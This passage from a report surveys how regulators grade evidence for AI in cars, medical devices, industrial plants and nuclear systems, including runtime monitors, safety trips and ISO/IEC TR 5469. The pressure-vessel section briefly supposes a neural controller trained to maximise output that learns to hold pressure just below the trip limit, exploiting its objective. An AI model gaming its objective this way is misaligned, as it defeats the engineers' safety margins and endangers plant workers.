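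The UN rules also require cars to obey traffic law and avoid collisions, so a maker with a good crash rate must still show that its cars stop for school buses where the law requires it. The *FIA's First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted (2026)*, a statement by the motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning, not "the definitive validation of this technology". That seems right, since much will depend on how strictly national authorities review the first safety cases.

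### National rules

The United States has no federal safety standard specific to automated driving. *An Overview of the NHTSA Office of Automation Safety Activities* (Balk, 2026) lists vehicle standards, exemptions and defects among the federal government's responsibilities, while states have their own laws on driverless cars. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if it suspects a defect. No federal official had to review a safety case before Waymo released the software that drove its cars past stopped school buses.

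The UN template may change this, but slowly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the text, or to tell the UN why it can't. In July 2026, NHTSA began collecting comments on new guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases. GlobalAutoRegs lists the comment deadline as July 2027.

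The EU requires approval before sale and has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended those rules in March. China is preparing mandatory standards that will build on the UN template. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standards will contain more detailed technical requirements, both for cars that need a driver as a fallback and for those that don't.

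Requiring approval before sale lets an outsider look for mistakes before the public is exposed to them. The American approach lets companies collect road evidence sooner, and Waymo's record suggests that this has prevented injuries. It also lets companies mainly decide for themselves what to test before each release.

### End-to-end driving models

Engineers have traditionally divided driving software into separate parts that identify objects, predict their movements and plan the car's path. Some companies, including Wayve and Tesla, have moved towards end-to-end models, in which a neural network learns to turn camera images more or less directly into a path or into steering and braking. These models can use details that a list of objects would leave out, such as a pedestrian's glance, and may handle unusual situations better. But engineers find them harder to break down into parts that they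 can check separately.

The rules don't set a different burden for end-to-end models. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the supplier association CLEPA, describes the UN text as "strictly technology-neutral". ISO/PAS 8800 isn't restricted to particular AI methods either. Under ISO 26262, a failure to brake for a pedestrian has the same severity, exposure and controllability whether it comes from one large network or from twenty small programs. The rating doesn't depend on how capable the model is or how well it drives on average.

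The same burden is harder to meet with an end-to-end model, however. With separate parts, a developer can check whether the car detected the bus, recognised the signals and then stayed stopped because of the planner. An end-to-end model may have no internal value that represents "signals active", so the developer can only observe whether the car moves. It also has fewer places to add redundancy or divide an ASIL D requirement. Retraining the model to fix its behaviour around buses may change how it behaves at roundabouts, so the developer has to repeat a much larger set of tests.

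In Waymo's school-bus defect, a change to the prediction function altered how another feature behaved, so dividing the software into functions doesn't prevent all such surprises. But engineers could trace the violations to that interaction and correct it within weeks. If an end-to-end model started passing stopped school buses, its developers might have to retrain it on more examples without knowing why it had failed.

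The technology can affect the type of evidence required in one way. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general report on AI in safety functions, groups AI technologies partly by how well existing safety standards can be applied to them. For the class where those standards are easiest to apply, ISO's road-vehicle document accepts that ISO 26262 may be sufficient. A large driving model would need other evidence in its safety case, such as far more scenario tests. This classification depends on how well engineers can demonstrate safety, not on how capable the model is.

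Developers can make an end-to-end model easier to check by training it to report what it sees, such as whether a bus has its stop arm out. These reports are useful for testing, but the model may not base its driving on them. A runtime monitor with its own bus detector is a stronger measure, since it prevents the car from moving while the bus's signals are on. The developer can then focus on gathering the strictest evidence for the monitor. A monitor works well for precise rules, such as those for school buses and red lights. It works less well for deciding how fast to drive past a school when children are nearby, which is where a more capable model might help most.

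## Medical devices: how intended use sets the burden

Aviation and car standards start from what a vehicle would do if one of its functions failed. Medical software often only shows someone a number or a sentence, so any harm depends on what that person does next. Regulators therefore start from the product's intended use, which is the purpose the maker gives it through labelling, claims and design.

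In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices, but it generally does not regulate AI for scheduling, billing or general wellness.

### Two ways of grading medical software

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical device software, has three safety classes. According to MathWorks, which sells engineering software, the class depends on the worst situation a malfunction could lead to, after accounting for risk controls outside the software.

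| Class | Worst possible harm | Main records the developer must produce |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury | Development plan, requirements, tests of the whole system, release and problem records |
| B | Non-serious injury | The same, plus an architecture, checks of each unit and tests of how the units work together |
| C | Death or serious injury | The same, plus a detailed design of every unit and its interfaces |

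An infusion pump's software belongs in class C if a fault in it could deliver ten times the right dose, but it can be in class A if the pump also has a mechanical limiter that keeps any overdose harmless. The standard sets no failure rate and no required level of structural coverage, so even class C requires much less than level A of DO-178C.

A second edition will replace the three classes with two levels. Level I essentially replaces class A, and Level II combines B and C, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). Critical Software reports that the final draft stage began in May 2026 and that the IEC forecasts publication in early to mid 2027. The scope will expand to all health software, but IntuitionLabs notes that the July 2026 draft puts its AI guidance in an annex with no mandatory requirements. Merging B and C removes the formal distinction between software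 that could cause a minor injury and software that could cause death. Members of a German standards committee are discussing whether makers could restore the distinction in their own development plans, according to the Johner Institute.

IEC 62304 covers how carefully developers build the software. It doesn't establish that the output is medically useful, and a flawless program can calculate a worthless risk score. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a matrix in 2014 that addresses this second question. It crosses the seriousness of the patient's condition with the weight of the output in the decision:

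| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives the next step in care | Output informs the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV calls for the strongest clinical evidence. The columns are similar to controllability in the car standard, because a doctor who treats the output as one fact among many can still catch a mistake.

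The matrix has no direct legal force in the United States. In 2017, the FDA adopted the forum's principles for clinical evaluation, which build on the matrix, as guidance. It withdrew that guidance on 7 January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The legally binding scale is the FDA's own, which runs from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk).

### One model, three uses

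A device's class and novelty determine how it reaches the US market. Most Class II devices go through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, which creates a new category that later devices can cite. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

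Suppose a hospital has one model that can read both text and head scans:

| Use | Status in the United States | Evidence the FDA would expect before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a report from the radiologist's written findings | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | None |
| Flags scans for earlier reading | Class II, usually by 510(k) | Accuracy on past scans, and time to notification |
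| Diagnoses without a doctor | De Novo or premarket approval, if no similar device exists | Probably a prospective clinical study |

The first use is an example from FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a set of slides for industry. The radiologist has already read the scan, and the model summarises the findings. It may also add a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, provided the radiologist reviews and finalises the text. If the model instead analyses the image to produce the findings, it becomes a device that the FDA oversees.

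The FDA created the category for the second use in 2018, when it authorised software from Viz.ai that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. The company compared the software with neuroradiologists on 300 past scans and showed that alerts could reach the specialist sooner. If such software misses a blockage, the patient may lose valuable time, but the scan stays in the normal queue, where a radiologist still reads it.

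For the third use, the best precedent is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the image. In its maker's prospective study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the software detected about 87 percent of those with more than mild disease. The FDA put it in Class II, the same class as the brain scan alert, although the evidence for the two differed. Missed eye disease may be found at the next annual screening, but a missed brain bleed may kill the patient that night, so an 87 percent detection rate would be hard to defend for a system that sends people home.

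### When advice to a doctor counts as a device

A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some decision support software from the definition of a device. The FDA published its current interpretation as final guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. To fall outside the definition, software has to meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory devices or streams of measurements.
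2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, discharge summaries and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

Software that gives a single specific recommendation fails the third condition. But under the new guidance, the FDA won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

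The FDA's paired examples show where it draws the line:

| Device rules not enforced | FDA oversight continues | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | Too little time to review the advice |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury | Too little time to review the advice |
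| Drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment | Also analyses brain scans | Medical image |
| Estimates the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during an operation from near real-time measurements | Too little time to review the advice |

The lung transplant example fits poorly with the idea that the evidence required follows the cost of failure. A wrong estimate could lead doctors to refuse a transplant that would have saved the patient, yet the maker needs no FDA review. The exemption depends on whether the doctor has time to catch the error.

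That is a reasonable safeguard if the doctor can check. Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly notice and correct a failure also seemed reasonable, but it did not hold in practice. The FDA recognises that people rely too much on automated suggestions, especially under time pressure. It recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm and which data they used. But that description doesn't explain why the model gave this patient a 30 percent risk of death.

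Software for patients doesn't qualify for this exemption, because the third condition requires the user to be a health professional. An app that calculates an insulin dose for a person with diabetes is therefore a device. FDA's guidance page, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), confirms that existing device policies still cover software for patients and caregivers.

The FDA's broader guidance on AI-enabled device software is still a draft. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the draft is dated 6 January 2025 and covers the content of applications and the design, development and maintenance of these devices. The FDA has put the final version on its B-list, which is for guidance it will publish if resources permit.

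### Updating a model within agreed limits

A maker normally has to apply again if it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This would discourage makers from retraining a model each time they got better data. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve an optional predetermined change control plan along with the device. The agency issued its final guidance for AI in December 2024, and the current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

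A plan has three parts: a description of each change the maker intends to make, the methods for developing and testing it, and an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The second part must include the pass marks for the tests, and it also covers how the maker will collect data and keep the test data away from the people who retrain the model.

The FDA gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during a procedure. The maker's plan allows updates that speed up detection as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above preset levels. Sensitivity is the share of cancers the system detects, and specificity is the share of healthy tissue it correctly leaves unmarked. The maker retrains the model, finds that it processes images 20 percent faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, records the result and releases the update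 without a new application. The maker would have to apply again to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan doesn't mention that change.

Every change must keep the device within its intended use. A plan may cover automatic updates and versions adapted to a single hospital, but most changes to the plan itself require a new application (Ballard Spahr, 2025). The FDA has authorised plans for devices on all three routes to market, according to Healthcare Dive.

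This is a sensible answer to a problem that aviation has mostly avoided by keeping networks fixed, but it depends on how the maker uses its tests. Suppose a retrained model that is too inaccurate has a 5 percent chance of passing. If the maker independently tests 20 such models and releases one that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. A good plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data.

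### How much evidence authorised devices have

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive. Researchers found large gaps in the public evidence for earlier groups of these devices.

In a 2021 paper in Nature Medicine, Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices. For 126 of them, the summaries reported only retrospective studies, which test software on data that hospitals have already collected. The summaries for the other four reported prospective studies, but none of those four was among the 54 devices that the researchers rated as high-risk. If evidence closely followed the consequences of failure, prospective studies would be more common for high-risk devices. However, the summaries may leave out some studies.

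Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues searched more widely in 2024, checking published research as well as FDA documents for 521 devices. They found no published clinical validation for 226 of them, or 43 percent. They counted 148 devices with prospective validation and 22 with randomised trials. Retrospective tests can be enough for software that measures the size of a tumour, because the right answer doesn't depend on how doctors react. Such tests are much weaker evidence for an alert meant to change what doctors do.

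In 2025, Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database and found that 60 of them, about 6 percent, had been recalled, with 182 recalls in all. Around 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the researchers link early recalls to missing clinical validation. The study was observational, so it can't show that a trial would have prevented any particular recall. Defects are also more likely to be found in widely used devices, and many recalls concern minor faults.

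### Clearance by similarity

The 510(k) route explains part of this pattern. A maker compares its device with an older one, called the predicate. If both have the same intended use and any difference in technology raises no new kind of safety question, the maker has to show that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The maker can often do this without a clinical trial.

Critics object that this measures similarity when it should measure safety. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, recommended replacing the 510(k) route. It pointed out that nobody had systematically assessed the safety and effectiveness of many of the original predicates, which were already on sale when Congress introduced device regulation in 1976. A new device can therefore be equivalent to one of them without anyone knowing whether either is safe and effective.

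Small differences can also add up. Suppose the first product detects 95 percent of bleeds and each new one passes if it is no more than two percentage points worse than its predicate. After five generations, a product could detect only 85 percent without any maker having failed a comparison. The FDA blocks one form of this problem in its change plan guidance. If a predicate has changed under such a plan, a new maker must compare its device with the version the FDA reviewed before those changes.

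The FDA's defenders reply that 510(k) clearance requires more than resemblance to an existing device. Class II devices often have special controls, rules for a particular type of device that can require clinical data. The brain scan category, for instance, requires performance testing. Comparison also spares makers from repeating trials that would teach doctors little, making it cheaper to improve an existing product. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the industry group AdvaMed argues the FDA's present powers are enough even for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wants the regulatory routes updated.

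Special controls can restore the link between a device's potential harm and the evidence required, but only if the FDA writes them well when it creates the category. Under the 510(k) route, the burden also depends on what is already on sale, so two devices that could do the same harm may need quite different evidence because only one has a suitable predicate.

### The FDA's proposed grid for generative AI

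Generative models accept open-ended questions and can answer the same question differently each time, so makers can't test every input. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use these models. The accompanying page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy.

The paper proposes a grid much like the international matrix. One axis runs from giving information, through directing someone to act, to acting without supervision. The other measures the harm from relying on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA ranks recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy low and advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department high. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep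 throat without supervision ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without supervision. Telling the patient to talk to a doctor doesn't lower the rating.

The evidence required would increase with the device's position on the grid. Makers would first run benchmarks, including tests of whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its intended scope and indicates uncertainty. They would then confirm the results clinically in one of five ways. The least demanding is a test on past patients' data. Another is shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a real clinic but nobody sees its answers. The most demanding is a prospective study. The FDA wants to evaluate the finished device, "and not the foundation model standing alone", so a high score for the underlying model would not be enough.

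Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's discussion paper doesn't specify the evidence for each region of the grid or relate the grid to Classes I to III. The law firm thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before sale tests one fixed version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. This is true, but monitoring finds a failure only after a patient has been exposed to it. By the 3/*p* rule, ruling out a rate of one fatal answer in 10,000 would take 30,000 real uses without a death. If the device did fail at that rate, about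 three patients would die over those 30,000 uses. The exchange therefore makes much more sense for questions about poison ivy than for questions about chest pain, where a wrong answer is more likely to be fatal.

The FDA had received hundreds of comments by the time the comment period closed in October, Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports grading devices by independence and consequence. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best placed to evaluate their tools.

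Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device. Its parent department told MedTech Dive that it hadn't. Innolitics points to an UpDoc product, cleared in December 2025, in which a language model talks to the patient while a fixed protocol operates underneath. The department may consider the product non-generative because of that protocol, which limits what the model can do, much as a runtime monitor does in a car.

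### Chatbots with no medical purpose

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer medical questions, but their makers offer them for almost any task. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA doesn't currently oversee commercial chatbots. If a company sold the same model as an adviser on chest pain, the FDA's proposed grid would put it near the top for consequence.

This gives companies a reason to avoid medical claims. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive describes most generative AI tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". A disclaimer doesn't always keep a product outside the FDA's rules, because the agency also looks at what the product does and how the company markets it. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that references to disease or urgent use can bring even low-risk software under the rules. But the FDA has much less to act on if a company never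 advertises a medical use for its chatbot.

The number of users matters too. Suppose five million people a week ask a chatbot whether they need emergency care, and one answer in 10,000 is dangerously wrong. That makes 500 dangerous answers a week. An authorised app with ten times the error rate but only 20,000 weekly users would give 20. The chatbot, released without review, gives 25 times as many dangerous answers even though it is more accurate and may well help many people who would otherwise have guessed.

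US regulators have discussed this gap but done less to close it. At an FDA advisory committee meeting in November 2025, experts raised concerns about people using unregulated chatbots for mental health support. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University told the committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. The 2026 discussion paper acknowledges that some or all of the generative tools now used in health care may fall outside the focus of device regulation, but doesn't identify which.

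Some US states restrict particular uses of AI or claims about its qualifications. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in August 2025, and a California law in force since January 2026 prohibits AI products from implying that they hold a health care licence. Private lawsuits are testing other rules, and one accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The EU's AI Act treats many medical AI devices as high-risk and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

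Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health. But device rules require a defined use, and a general chatbot doesn't have one. Its maker would have to validate answers about every disease or make the chatbot refuse medical questions, which could also hurt people who have no doctor to ask.

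A narrower duty would be more practical. A regulator could require widely used chatbots to pass tests for a few foreseeable, dangerous situations, such as chest pain, overdose and suicidal thoughts. The FDA's proposed benchmark for recognising emergencies would suit this purpose, but the agency has proposed it only for medical devices.

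## Industrial and nuclear systems: simple safety functions around complex AI

Industrial plants can use components as unpredictable as a general chatbot because engineers define what must never happen and use a much simpler system to prevent it. The AI proposes an action, a simple runtime monitor checks it, and a proven fallback takes over if the action fails the check.

### Simplex and runtime assurance

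The best-known version of this design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Simplex has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a switch between them. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the older 747's.

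The switching rule keeps the system safe whatever the complex controller does. A state is recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from there on. Before each action, the monitor computes every state the action could lead to. If all of them are recoverable, the complex controller may act; otherwise, the simple one takes over. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, even if the complex controller picks its actions at random.

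A warehouse robot moving at 2 metres per second can speed up or brake at 2 metres per second squared, and a monitor checks it ten times a second. If the AI commands full acceleration, the robot will cover 0.21 metres before the next check and reach 2.2 metres per second, from which it needs another 1.21 metres to stop. The monitor can allow the command only if the nearest obstacle is more than 1.42 metres away. This calculation is easy to verify, but its result is reliable only if the figures are accurate. On an oily floor, the robot may need much more room.

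Aviation engineers call the approach runtime assurance. In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published a practice for it, F3269, which at first applied to drones. The monitor and the fallback must meet the assurance level required for the hazard, so the complex component can have a lower one.

US Air Force F-16s have used the same idea since 2014, with a human pilot as the complex component. Their automatic ground collision avoidance system continuously calculates the path of an emergency pull-up and compares it with a terrain map. When that path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level and climbs. It has saved several pilots, including some who had passed out.

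### A pressure vessel with an AI controller

Suppose a chemical company lets a neural network control the heating of a pressure vessel to increase output. As in the earlier example, the tolerable rate is one burst in 20,000 years. A separate trip cuts the heat and opens a vent when the pressure reaches a fixed limit. The trip only has to compare the measured pressure with that limit, and it has its own sensors, logic unit and valves.

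The trip's SIL depends on how often the AI drives the pressure to the limit:

| Pressure reaches the limit | The trip may fail | Level of the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 years | Once in 200 demands | SIL 2 |
| Once in 10 years | Once in 2,000 demands | SIL 3 |
| Once a year | Once in 20,000 demands | SIL 4 |
| All the time | 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour | SIL 4 |

The AI controller has no SIL because it is not part of the safety system. For such a controller, IEC 61508 doesn't let the company claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years. The company can therefore use the second row of the table, but to use the first it would have to develop the AI as a safety system too. A more capable controller doesn't lower the trip's SIL until somebody has produced the evidence required for a safety system.

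Even the second row needs evidence. By the 3/*p* rule, showing that the pressure reaches the limit less than once in ten years takes 30 years of operation without it happening, or one year on 30 identical vessels. Training can also make the pressure reach the limit more often. If the reaction runs faster at high pressure, a network trained to maximise output may learn to hold the vessel just below the limit, where any small disturbance sets off the trip. The last row doesn't need this evidence because it assumes the worst about the AI, but it requires a much more reliable trip.

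The limit must also leave the trip enough time to act. Suppose the vessel is safe up to 12 bar, the sensor may read 0.2 bar too low, and the trip takes five seconds to act, after which heat already in the vessel adds 0.8 bar. If the heater can raise the pressure by 0.1 bar per second, the limit can be no higher than 10.5 bar. With a heater four times as strong, it can be no higher than 9 bar. Engineers have to base the limit on the fastest pressure rise the equipment can produce, even if the AI normally heats the vessel slowly.

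### Hazards that a monitor can't catch

A pressure trip protects only against high pressure. Suppose the AI learns to save energy by letting the vessel cool and reheating it many times a day. Each cycle strains the steel slightly, and cracks grow in the wall until the vessel bursts at 8 bar, well below the trip's limit. The trip would not act, even though it was working correctly. Engineers could also limit the number of cycles, but only if they had thought of this hazard.

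Perception is even harder to monitor. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that a monitor can make AI usable in cars at ASIL D by detecting when the AI has failed and triggering a safe state. This works if the monitor can detect the AI's errors. A pressure sensor measures the hazard directly, but no equally simple sensor detects that a network has missed a pedestrian. The monitors that Dario and colleagues tried on a runway detector caught only about half of its errors. A radar that stops the car for any solid object ahead is a better monitor because it doesn't need to recognise the object, although it would also stop for some harmless ones.

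The fallback must be able to reach a safe state. The robot can stop, but an airplane at 30,000 feet can't, so its fallback has to keep it flying and eventually land it. If only the complex component can find a runway in fog, a simple autopilot that takes over in fog can keep the airplane flying but can't land it.

A nuclear reactor is in between, because control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds but pumps may have to remove heat from the fuel for days. Just after shutdown, the fuel still produces about 6 percent of its full-power heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down correctly after the earthquake, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

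### How a shared cause spoils the multiplication

Plants usually avoid needing a SIL 4 trip by adding another layer of protection. If the AI drives the pressure to the limit once a year, the company could fit a spring-loaded relief valve that fails once in 100 demands. The trip could then be SIL 2 and fail once in 200 demands, because both would fail together on average once in 20,000 years (1/100 × 1/200 = 1/20,000).

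This multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Suppose that on one demand in 1,000, sticky residue has blocked both the valve and the pipe to the trip's pressure sensor. The vessel would then burst about once in 950 years instead of once in 20,000.

Engineers often estimate the effect with a fraction β, the share of each channel's failures that also disables the other. If each channel fails with probability *p*, the probability that both fail is about

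β*p* + (1 − β)²*p*².

For two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands, this gives:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both channels fail | Compared with independent channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Once in 1,000,000 demands | – |
| 1% | Once in 91,000 | 11 times as often |
| 5% | Once in 19,600 | 51 times as often |
| 10% | Once in 9,900 | 101 times as often |

At 5 percent, shared causes account for 98 percent of the double failures. A third channel with the same weakness would barely help.

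In February 1983, the automatic shutdown system failed on a reactor at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. A signal should have opened two circuit breakers, either of which would have dropped the control rods. Both stuck because of poor maintenance, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later.

Sharing a sensor between the AI and its monitor is especially dangerous, because one fault can both cause the emergency and disable the protection. Suppose the AI and the trip both read a sensor that sticks at 8 bar once in 50 years. The AI is set to hold 9 bar, so it keeps heating, and the trip does nothing because it also reads 8 bar. With no other protection, the vessel bursts about once in 50 years, which is 400 times the acceptable rate, however good the trip's logic is.

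Neural networks can share less visible weaknesses, such as the same gap in their training data. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) lists ways to make redundant AI components differ, including separate teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. These measures should reduce β, but they don't show how large it is, and Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that it won't be zero. Pairing a network with a check against a fixed pressure limit is better than pairing it with a second network, because the check and the network have so little in common.

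### ISO/IEC TR 5469: where the AI sits and how verifiable it is

Older standards gave engineers little help with AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) says IEC 61508 advises against AI at SIL 2 and above, although the entry it cites concerns only AI that corrects faults. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published fuller guidance in TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements.

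TR 5469 first gives each AI component a usage level, which depends on its relation to the safety function. The examples here apply the levels to the pressure vessel:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network decides when to trip |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | A network looks for signs that the trip's valve is sticking |
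| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the trip's code |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't decide automatically | An AI tool writes the code for a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The AI controller changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An isolated network predicts product quality |

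The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical national edition, combines the usage level with a second scale, the technology class. Developers can build and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but developers can identify additional methods for the rest. For Class III, no known method would reduce the risk enough.

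Existing standards are enough for every class at usage level D. At all other levels, Class II needs additional requirements, and TR 5469 offers no acceptable set of requirements for Class III.

The technology class grades how verifiable the AI is, not its capability or the harm it could do. A simple formula whose values engineers chose by hand is Class I, and a deep neural network is more likely to be Class II or III. More capable models are often harder to verify, but a new proof method could move a network from Class III to Class II without changing its weights. A single system can also contain components of different classes. The library that multiplies a network's numbers may be Class I even if the network is Class III.

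Neither scale replaces the hazard classification. The trip's SIL still comes from the consequences of a burst, and TR 5469's grid does not include SIL. A Class II network in a SIL 1 function can therefore fall into the same cell as one in a SIL 4 function, and developers have to work out how much more evidence the second one needs.

The pressure vessel's AI controller is at level C, so if it is also Class III, TR 5469 gives no acceptable way to use it, even with a good trip. The company could try to argue for level D by designing the trip for constant demand, as in the last row of the first table. The AI's behaviour would then not affect the trip's required reliability.

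A recent hydrogen project shows how much can depend on the choice between C and D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an AI system for refuelling ships. If hydrogen leaks, the system estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread, with a range of uncertainty. Operators can then act before the gas reaches a flammable concentration. If it does reach that concentration, a conventional emergency shutdown acts automatically, whatever the AI predicts.

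Flehmig and colleagues put their AI at level D because the shutdown is independent of it. But they want operators to use the forecasts to avoid emergency shutdowns, which could fit TR 5469's example of level C, AI that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system. The AI and the shutdown can also use the same sensor readings, so a faulty sensor could cause errors in both. The design still seems reasonable, provided the shutdown would be good enough without the AI and operators never delay a manual shutdown because of a reassuring forecast. The researchers have tested the forecasts only on data from an open-ended channel, not a ship's compartment.

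### The successor, TS 22440

ISO and IEC are turning this advice into a technical specification, TS 22440. They planned a single document, then replaced it in May 2024 with three parts. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 worked examples. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group from the international committees on AI and functional safety is writing them.

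The specification covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, developers are meant to use Part 1 with existing functional safety standards. They would therefore still take the SIL from IEC 61508 or a standard derived from it.

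TS 22440 is unfinished. Comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft in October. The next edition of IEC 61508, which refers developers to outside guidance on AI, may therefore be published before the most relevant guidance is.

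### What nuclear regulators accept

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators also sort AI uses by how autonomous the AI is and how serious its failure would be. The paper sets out shared, non-binding principles, and each regulator still makes its own decisions.

When a failure could seriously affect safety but people have time to check the AI's output, the regulators want a robust check. This would apply to an AI tool that helps design a safety system. When there is no time to check, either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must limit the damage.

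The regulators point out that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone can't give significant assurance for most AI systems. Without that probability, engineers can't include the AI in a multiplication like the one for the relief valve. The regulators suggest that integrity may have to come from the surrounding architecture rather than from the AI itself. They prefer measures such as conventional systems that limit the AI's inputs and outputs, and the simplest possible technology working alongside it. For some uses, they think the consequences of failure may be so severe that AI would be very hard to justify.

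They also warn about indirect effects. For example, if an AI system recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine and the turbine then trips more often, the reactor has to shut down more often too, which puts extra demand on its safety systems. Under TR 5469, this AI would be at level C.

Later work has added detail without changing this position. According to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), a review by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found its regulations flexible enough for AI, though an official cautioned that explainability is harder to verify. An NRC working group has considered 71 regulatory guides with possible gaps. The recommendations it received include new guidance on testing for rare events and on fail-safe design.

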